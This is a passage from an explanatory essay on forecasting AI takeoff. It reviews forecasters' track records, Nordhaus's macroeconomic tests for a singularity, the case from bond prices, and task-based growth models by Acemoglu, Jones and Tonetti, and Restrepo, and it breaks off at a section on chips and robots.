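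Whether the trend applies to ordinary work is less certain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

Naam estimates that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records of its own research and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the ratio stayed constant, performance on real work would trail benchmark performance by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the ratio is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. He also discusses two possible objections, that some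 of the internal tasks were impossible and that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, is far ahead.

### Todd's scoring

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events, including his own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
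| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers' median) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

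He blames his errors mostly on caution. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. He had also underrated small gains on hard tests, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Todd's list favours subjects in which AI has improved fastest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose respondents expected a top SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025. The actual best was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Todd acknowledges that forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now were right.

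### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back mostly because of corrections to the model, but events that year also supported later dates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a reasonable case for time horizons of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. He estimated that time horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 over the longer record, so progress was faster than before but without the large jumps he had thought possible.

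A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* took GPT-5's result as strong evidence against the shrinking doubling times in *AI 2027*. GPT-5 had reached a 25-minute horizon at 80% reliability, and he compared this with a graph that showed four hours by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that the graph was wrong, so the result counted against a curve that the April 2025 model hadn't produced. Horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve but 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model.

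In 2026 the evidence shifted toward faster progress. In January Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours, at 50% reliability, by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, though the newer tasks are harder. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in April, partly because of Claude Opus 4.6, and again in November, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

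That assessment is the first real test of the models' feedback. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate on fixed compute. He argues that it rules out the most severe bottlenecks. If AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast and algorithms normally supply half of that progress, then algorithms are improving 2.4 times as fast. That exceeds the limit in the earlier example of a laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5, where even unlimited AI labour could only double the pace. At the low end of METR's range, however, algorithms would be improving only about 1.5 times as fast, which is below that limit. Davidson adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, especially if new algorithms work only in larger training runs.

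### Re-estimating every quarter

In April 2026 and again in August, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder to an earlier date, by about two years in total. New evidence can justify large revisions, but the direction of a well-calibrated forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable. Kokotajlo's three consecutive revisions towards earlier dates, counting November's, suggest that he was reacting too slowly. Todd found the same habit in his own forecasts.

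How much a model constrains its users depends on which inputs they change. In April Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time, and METR's later figure of 3.6 months supports him. He also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement could have contradicted this second change, so its effect on the forecast date reflected only his impression.

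Because the forecasters had saved predictions from the model's August version, they could see in November that it had made the speed-up implied by METR's report look very unlikely. Without that record, they could have revised their views without noticing how large the surprise was. Keeping only the runs that match the report makes the model fit again but doesn't test it. The next test will come soon, because those runs give a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

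## Looking for an approaching singularity in macroeconomic data

If AI made growth explosive, national statistics would eventually show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which circulated in draft from 2015, William Nordhaus (2021) worked out which statistics would change and in which direction. He counted any growth above 20% a year as a singularity, a much lower threshold than infinite output, and still concluded that the singularity was not near.

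### Two routes to faster growth

The first route to faster growth is through demand. Suppose information services get 10% cheaper each year relative to everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between them and other goods is 1.5, people buy so much more that spending on them rises by about 5% a year relative to other spending. The fast-improving sector then makes up a growing share of the economy, and total growth rises towards that sector's rate. At an elasticity of 0.5 the sector's share shrinks instead, which is the effect Baumol described. Even in the favourable case, growth stops rising once information accounts for nearly all spending, so this route can't produce a singularity.

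Nordhaus tested whether American spending has shifted toward goods whose prices fall fastest, using data on 89 categories since 1929. The categories with the fastest-falling prices took a slightly smaller share of spending over time, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Spending on information technology rose as its price fell, but demand was not consistently elastic.

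The second route runs through production. Output grows at a rate of

g_Y = α × (g_A + g_K) + (1 − α) × g_L

where α is capital's share of income, g_A is how fast capital improves, and g_K and g_L are the growth rates of capital and labour. Here the elasticity that matters is between capital and labour as a whole, not between tasks. If it is above one, firms respond to cheaper computing by using so much of it that α rises towards 1. Output then grows as fast as capital improves and accumulates, and since output pays for more capital, growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went off the chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrank towards nothing, yet by year 80 their wages were growing by 200% a year.

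Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. No machine in the simulation does research. Nordhaus's tests therefore look for an economy accumulating information capital, such as computers and software, and could easily miss AI that is improving itself inside a few companies.

### Six tests and a date

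Nordhaus derived six tests from the production route and applied them to data up to about 2015. The table's last column adds newer evidence from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which reran three of the tests.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
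| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Not rerun |
| Productivity growth rising | Failed | 2.1% in the latest year, against 2.2% since 1947 |
| Capital's share of income rising | Passed | Highest on record |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Failed | Not rerun |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Passed | Computing equipment back to its share of the early 2000s, software and R&D still rising |
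| Rapid productivity growth that statistics miss | Failed | Not rerun |

The forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists two further signs from the published version: capital goods should be getting very cheap, and wage growth should be speeding up. At the time, capital goods prices outside computing were falling slowly, and wage growth was slowing. Wage growth still isn't speeding up. Real hourly pay rose 2.2% in 2024, 1.4% in 2025 and 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

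For the two tests that passed, Nordhaus asked how long the trend would take to reach singular growth. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The actual share was about 40% in 2015 and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000:

(80 − 40) / 0.47 = 85 years

which leads to 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the period used for the trend. He called such projections primitive.

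The same calculation with current data gives nearly the same date. Labour received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, so the non-labour share was 47.0%. At the old pace, the non-labour share would take 70 years to rise another 33 points, reaching 80% in about 2097.

A shorter trend gives a very different answer. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a labour share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026. If the fall of 1.1 points in half a year continued at the same pace, capital's share would reach 80% around 2041. But the Bureau revised its figures in November, so some of that fall may reflect the revision. Higher tariffs can also lower labour's share without any automation, because official output includes taxes on production and imports. Haver Analytics removes these taxes and finds that labour's share fell from 69% to 61% between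 2000 and 2022, but that the further decline many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

### The Stanford rerun

The Stanford lab launched its tracker of 12 indicators in June 2026. On 1 July the lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. It rated six indicators as neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity. It rated four as mild evidence of a transformation, two as strong evidence, and none as evidence against one.

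For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that mostly run from 1997 to 2019, simulates many ways the series could have continued, and checks where the latest year's value falls among them. A result in the top 20% counts as mild evidence and one in the top 5% as strong. Six of the twelve indicators received one of these ratings, compared with the two or three expected by chance if the indicators were unrelated. But the simulations hold each trend flat from 2010 on, so an indicator can score highly just by continuing to climb at its old pace. By the lab's own description, this happened with the two indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business capital, both of which were already rising before modern AI.

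Two of the neutral indicators come closer to what growth theorists mean by full automation. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital, counting every supplier. The figure would be 100% for machines that people no longer help to build. In electronics it is flat or falling slightly, and the highest figure for any industry is lower than it was earlier this century. Factories that run themselves therefore don't appear to be what is raising capital's share in the economy as a whole.

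The lab left out Nordhaus's test of the capital-output ratio because it is unclear whether the ratio would rise or fall. Capital might accumulate before automation raises output, as he expected, but once machines no longer need workers, each machine should produce more, and the ratio would fall. Nachtrieb (2026), in *Equations of Motion for an Economy*, proposes watching for that second effect. In 75 years of American data, he finds no rise in what a dollar of new capital produces, even during the spread of computers and the internet. If AI raised that figure by 1% a year, economic growth would nearly double within the lifetime of a typical piece of capital, but that lifetime is about 13 years, so the test is slow.

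### Productivity and the building boom

A data centre counts towards GDP when it is built, whether or not the AI inside turns out to be useful. The economist Storm calls the AI industry the principal source of growth in an otherwise "sclerotic" American economy. This is plausible because the estimated increase in the largest cloud companies' capital spending between 2025 and 2026 is a little over 1% of American GDP, although imported chips and foreign sites add nothing to American output. Capital spending contributes to growth only while it keeps rising.

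Output per hour is a better guide to whether AI makes work more productive:

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

U.S. productivity has grown faster recently than it did in the 2010s. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* puts the rate at 2.7% from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, although starting the period just as growth picked up makes the rate look higher. The timing also doesn't fit AI well, because productivity growth peaked in 2024 and then slowed while AI improved faster than ever.

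Output per hour rose 7.7% between 2022 and 2025. At its 2007 to 2019 pace, it would have risen 4.6%. Even if AI caused the entire difference, it had made work only about 3% more productive. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, where AI only matches people at the tasks it automates and those people move immediately to other tasks, that corresponds to automating about 3% of work.

Some of the difference surely has other causes. The Indeed Hiring Lab suspects that employers are getting more out of their existing staff, which can't go on forever. The building boom may also raise productivity temporarily, if firms meet the extra demand with workers and equipment that were partly idle. The figures are also unsteady. In November the Bureau raised its estimate for the second quarter from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%, a revision as large as the gap between productivity growth in this business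 cycle and the last.

Nordhaus accepted that economic statistics understate progress in products such as mobile phones. But if businesses were buying much better technology than the statistics recorded, productivity should have surged in the industries that use it, and it hadn't. Even Kurzweil conceded a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*.

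### What bond prices imply

These figures all describe the recent past, whereas long-term interest rates depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that people who expect transformative AI have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them later if AI makes them rich, and nothing if it kills everyone. Either way, they want to spend more and lend less now, so borrowers must offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Rates should rise even on government bonds, which *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) notes have no direct connection to AI.

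A simple case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose investors see a probability p that, before a bond matures, AI will either kill them or make them so rich that the repayment hardly matters. The repayment is then worth something only with probability 1 − p, so the bond's price falls by that factor and its annual yield rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T

where T is the number of years to maturity.

| Probability before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
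|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors shared the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, 10-year real yields would be far outside their usual range. But the effect would be hard to tell apart from ordinary bond market movements if investors gave those forecasts a 10% chance of being right.

Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong, and they developed the theory further in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The Stanford lab rated the 10-year real yield as neutral in its June 2026 tracker and as mild evidence in July, though both times it described the yield as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range.

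The weakest step in this argument is inferring from market prices that takeoff isn't near. Low interest rates show that investors as a group don't expect a takeoff soon, but they may be wrong, since most groups of forecasters have underestimated AI. Markets normally correct such errors because someone who knows better can profit, but profiting is harder here. A trader who shorts long-term bonds gains only when other investors change their minds. If they do so only once takeoff has begun, the trader will have held an expensive position for years and will profit when money matters least.

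People might also respond to AI by saving more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings treatments for ageing that no one can buy today, a dollar may be worth more in the future, even to someone much richer. Workers who expect machines to take their jobs have good reason to save while they still earn wages. And people who fear a catastrophe may plan only for the case in which they survive, which would leave rates unchanged.

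High interest rates would also be ambiguous, because government deficits, central banks and borrowing to build data centres all affect them. That borrowing might explain July's reading even if no investor expects explosive growth.

Corporate investment, another forward-looking measure, implies more optimism. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. They calculate that the spending projected through 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold, which would be an enormous boom for one industry but well short of a singularity.

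### How late the warning would come

An economic takeoff already under way would be hard to miss. If the annual growth rate started at 2% and doubled every year, it would reach 8% after two years, far more than revisions to the data could explain.

A software intelligence explosion could go a long way before it shows up in macroeconomic data. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If that tripled every year, it would take about two more years to reach 1%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, AI could take over AI research while AI companies' sales are still a tiny fraction of world GDP.

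Ordinary growth figures are therefore strong evidence against a takeoff already under way, but very weak evidence against one a few years off. Suppose productivity growth would look normal 95% of the time with no takeoff in prospect, 90% of the time three years before an economic takeoff, and 5% of the time during one. Seeing normal growth then cuts the odds of a current takeoff, relative to no takeoff in prospect, by a factor of 19, and the odds of one in three years by about 5%.

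## Why mainstream economists expect slower growth

Many economists expect growth to stay normal for a long time. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimates that AI will add 1.1% to 1.6% to American GDP over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. If GDP grew 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it would be almost 14 times as large after ten years. Economists who expect normal growth and those who expect explosive growth use similar task-based models, but they use different numbers and leave out different things.

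### Acemoglu's three numbers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by those tasks' share of GDP times the average cost saving. He took the first number, that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, from a study of American jobs. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, gives the second: it would pay to automate 23% of those tasks. MIT reports a productivity gain of roughly 0.05% a year, or 0.5% over the decade, which implies an average cost saving of about 11%:

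0.20 × 0.23 × 0.11 = 0.5%

GDP rises by more than this because higher productivity encourages investment. Larger inputs give larger gains:

| Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 100% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 28% | 7% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The third row is one way to get the 0.7 percentage points a year that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated after questioning some of Acemoglu's choices. Even the last row gives only 4% a year. No inputs can produce explosive growth, because the formula is an approximation for small changes and gives at most a doubling, even if every task becomes free. If the cost of everything fell by 93%, the same resources would produce 14 times as much, but the formula would give a gain of 93%.

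The 23% is the easiest input to dispute because it comes from a study of computer vision. A language model can do many different tasks without a separate system for each, so the profitable share may be much higher. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses newer studies to re-estimate the affected share of the economy and the cost savings. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. His formula has no term for AI that speeds up research.

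### Automation since 1950

Economists are also cautious because American income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises a journal article by Charles Jones, raises the possibility that the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, AI may only help maintain that rate rather than raise it.

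Jones's explanation is that production has weak links, tasks that limit output however well everything else goes. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much weak links matter. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. In the private business sector as a whole, the automated share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

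Combining these shares with official productivity data, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Productivity growth came mostly from shifting more tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the same rate, 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared.

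These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If automation was actually half as fast, machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, of 0.3. At 0.5, the 87% becomes an implausible 134%. Jones and Tonetti support their low value with published estimates for capital and labour, and with the fall in computers' share of business income from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

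### An explosion that takes decades

With σ this low, even unlimited AI has modest effects if it covers only part of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that an infinite supply of software would raise GDP by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less at σ = 0.3. If AI instead did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3.

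That calculation leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, so the displaced workers produce nothing. If the displaced workers are half the workforce and move into the remaining human work, and are equally good at it, the gain is 48%. This is more than twice as large, but still a small gain from infinite cognitive labour.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas, which improve machines, which take over more tasks. In one version, automation continues as it has in the private business sector. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Charles Jones's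 slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise the 2040 figure to 13%. But the fast version starts at over 4% growth, about twice the actual rate.

The slow version is less reassuring for sceptics than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. Below one, growth eventually settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. In the slow version Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, so the economy is heading for growth of 19% a year. It just takes an extremely long time to get there. By their approximate formula, with the same pace of automation, Φ passes one if σ is above about a third. The prediction of slow growth this century is therefore much sturdier than any prediction that growth will stay slow.

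Jones and Tonetti ran the slow version for three cases: full automation at a definite date, 3% of tasks never automated, and something in between. Growth was indistinguishable across the three for 75 years, so growth data would be of little use in predicting which one would occur.

### One field of research at a time

AI could move the economy off this slow path by speeding up research, but research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines (including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers). In his main example, σ is 0.5 and machines take a third of the budget. The middle column below gives the largest possible speed-up if every machine becomes infinitely productive. The last column applies his equations to the case where AI improves only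 half of the machine work and leaves the rest, such as running a particle accelerator, unchanged.

| Human research tasks AI takes over | All machine work improves | Half of it improves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 2.25-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold | 18-fold |

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over more than half of the human tasks, however capable it is, and much more than half if experiments remain slow. Benjamin Jones therefore expects the effects to vary widely by field. Superintelligence could transform pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly. AI's solutions in 2026 to famous mathematical problems fit this pattern.

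He cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that found a σ of about 0.5 in the typical field. But the study compared teams made up of different people and didn't vary what machines could do, so it is indirect evidence about AI. He suggests measuring σ experimentally by changing the inputs to particular research tasks and recording how much the final result improves.

Even a tenfold speed-up in several fields might not make the whole economy grow ten times as fast, because slowly improving industries hold back quickly improving ones. Benjamin Jones thinks a much smaller change would still matter a great deal. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years instead of 15-fold.

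### When AI can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts where these models have trouble arriving, in an economy where enough computation can do any kind of work, physical work included. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while literature and hospitality may be supplementary. As computing power grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. If every task is a bottleneck, output becomes

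Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A converts computation into output. People and chips now add to each other's output instead of limiting it. Suppose Q is ten times H and grows by 30% a year. Output grows by 27% in the first year. Workers receive an eleventh of all income at first, but less than 1% ten years later.

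Wages stop growing in this economy, but they don't fall to zero, because a worker still saves the computation that a replacement would use. Restrepo calculates that people would earn more on average than in a world without such AI. People may also keep some supplementary work indefinitely. Fortune (2026) reports his explanation that much of what people do isn't important enough to spend computing power on.

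Restrepo's model allows rapid growth, because output grows as fast as computing power, whatever that rate is. He finds no singularity even when AI does the science, but he takes the growth of computing power as given, so the economy can't accelerate by building chips faster. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, argue that this assumption hides the most important part of the transition. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, though they note that the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Scarce minerals could also limit output. They also doubt Restrepo's optimistic result on wages, because he compares full automation with no automation, while today's workers would start from partial automation.

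### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides in their 2023 paper *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They found three reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as today's:

- Investment can enlarge an AI workforce but not a human one. A larger workforce also produces more ideas, so doubling labour and capital more than doubles output.
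- The AI workforce could grow very quickly, which would raise growth sharply even without extra ideas.
- Automating many tasks within a few years would compress a large one-off gain into a short period.

"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" weighs the case for explosive growth against nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

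Potlogea and Ho defend Epoch AI's GATE model and argue that its results make confident scepticism about explosive growth hard to justify. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks growth would stay normal even if AI could do all work. But Jones and Tonetti don't hold that view, since growth also explodes in their model once machines take over the last tasks. They leave open whether every task will be automated, while GATE assumes that this will happen with enough effective compute.

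Acemoglu's formula also leaves out the feedback through AI research, which Anton Korinek's four-sector model with Davidson and Halperin includes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds the same gap in Jones and Tonetti's model. Because a single stock of ideas improves all machines in that model, it can't represent AI that improves AI, or companies that aim their research at whichever task is holding them back. Over a few years the omission may matter little, since faster research added almost nothing to output in Korinek's extreme scenario for 2030. However, the model behind that scenario also leaves out some of the feedback.

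### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the gap comes from the choice of period. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, while Restrepo's results describe a distant limit, so both could be right. In the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that the vast majority of weak links must disappear before growth accelerates, which is compatible with explosive growth later.

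The rest of the disagreement is mostly about how fast automation will proceed. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, once machines are plentiful, output per person grows at roughly the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, where the automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Their historical figures give 1.7% / 0.7, or 2.4% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, eleven times the historical pace.

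Changing σ would affect this less than the long debate about bottlenecks suggests. If σ is higher than 0.3, each automated task adds more to output, but automation must then have been slower in the past, or growth would have been faster than it was. Historical growth therefore constrains σ and the pace of past automation fairly well together but rather poorly on their own. It can't show how many times faster AI will take over tasks than earlier machines did.

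Acemoglu models AI as a tool that makes a given task cheaper, whereas Epoch AI models it as labour whose supply investors can multiply. So far, AI has rapidly taken over research work inside Anthropic, but productivity figures suggest that it has automated very little work in the American economy as a whole. Records of how much work AI finishes without people would help to show which model fits each industry.

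Forecasts about the hardest tasks to automate still rest mostly on judgement. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. By the blog's account, nearly all of its disagreement with Jones comes from one forecast, that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade. If they do, σ between human tasks stops mattering, and growth is limited by things like energy instead. People can check the robot forecast within a few years, unlike forecasts about the very last task.

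## What the models leave out

Robots are one of several things that most takeoff models omit. An omission does little harm if the missing factor keeps pace with something the model includes. A modeller can ignore electricity, for example, as long as the power supply grows as fast as the stock of chips. But AI will speed up some things far more than others, so proportions that held for years may stop holding during takeoff. How much an omission matters also depends on the forecast. A model without chip factories may be adequate for a six-month takeoff but misleading for a ten-year one.

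### Data

The Full Takeoff Model leaves out training data, and the AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Historical estimates of algorithmic progress usually attribute to algorithms any improvement that compute doesn't explain, so they include the gains from better data.

Gains from better data may be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress can't be repeated, because filtering bad text out of a training set helps only once. Companies also pay for expert examples and practice tasks, and the usual measures of research effort omit this spending. If it has grown faster than staff and compute, the true returns to research are lower than the estimates. There is hardly any public data on this spending to check whether it has.

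Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid both problems by using reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the model's attempts. The same method suits AI research, since an AI can change an algorithm, run it and measure the result.

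Trial and error works less well where feedback comes from the physical world. Suppose an AI needs 50 successive rounds of it to master a skill. The rounds take about eight hours if each is a ten-minute test of a program, but almost two years if each is a two-week experiment on living cells. Running many experiments at once doesn't help when each depends on the last.

Data are therefore more likely to delay the step from AI research to other fields than to delay AI research itself. In the August update, Lifland guesses that modelling data would make the forecast date for the Automated Coder a little later, mainly if AI-generated data turn out to be a poor substitute. The effect could also go the other way. AI may learn to design its own practice tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues cite work arguing that most new algorithms get more out of the same data. Treating data as part of algorithms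 seems fair for forecasting a coding AI, but much less so for forecasting superintelligence in every field.

### When research speeds up and the economy doesn't

In the Full Takeoff Model, a single number, effective compute, determines both how well AI does research and how much other work it can do. The model therefore doesn't separate what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which don't.

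Let E be the percentage by which dA/dt, the rate of algorithmic improvement, rises when algorithmic efficiency A rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if E is above one. Let p be the percentage by which broad ability rises for each 1% gain in A. Broad ability accelerates only if

E + d(log p)/d(log A) > 1

The second term is negative if algorithmic gains become less and less useful outside AI research. Suppose E is 1.2 and p halves with every tenfold gain in efficiency. The second term is then −0.3 and the sum is 0.9, so the two kinds of progress move in opposite directions:

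| Algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic progress | Broad gain per unit of it | Pace of broad progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Nobody has measured how p changes, but AI ability was very uneven in 2026. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yet in a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Some of this gap reflects slow adoption rather than a lack of ability.

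Even broadly capable AI raises GDP only if someone uses it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that companies in the middle of an intelligence explosion would probably release few new models, because they would rather spend the resources on speeding up the explosion. The result would be a data centre full of superintelligences "in a world which is otherwise unchanged".

If AI progress is narrow, a model with a single measure of ability will tend to predict economic effects too early. It could also predict them too late. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow AI working to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for AI systems to learn efficiently on the job, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

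### Growth spurts

A related simplification is to treat all software as one technology with one rate of improvement. AI will probably help with some parts much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this unevenness can produce a temporary spurt that looks self-sustaining at first.

In their example of a system that needs two processes, the compute each one uses adds up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

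AI improves only the second process. If both processes initially use the same amount of resources, making the second 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the second is ten times as efficient, another 1% improvement in it raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%, and after a hundredfold improvement, by only 0.01%. The feedback can therefore accelerate progress at first but later become far too weak to do so, even though AI is still just as good at improving the second process.

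A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If a piece of software uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and least with designing new architectures. They add that AI agents working alone on an algorithm often run out of improvements quickly.

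Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 could be partly a spurt of this kind. Public data can't confirm this because they show how fast its models improved but not which parts of the software improved most. If it was a spurt, forecasts that extend the recent trend to the end of 2027 are too early. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a breakdown of efficiency gains by type of algorithm, which would help answer the question.

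### Chips, factories and robots

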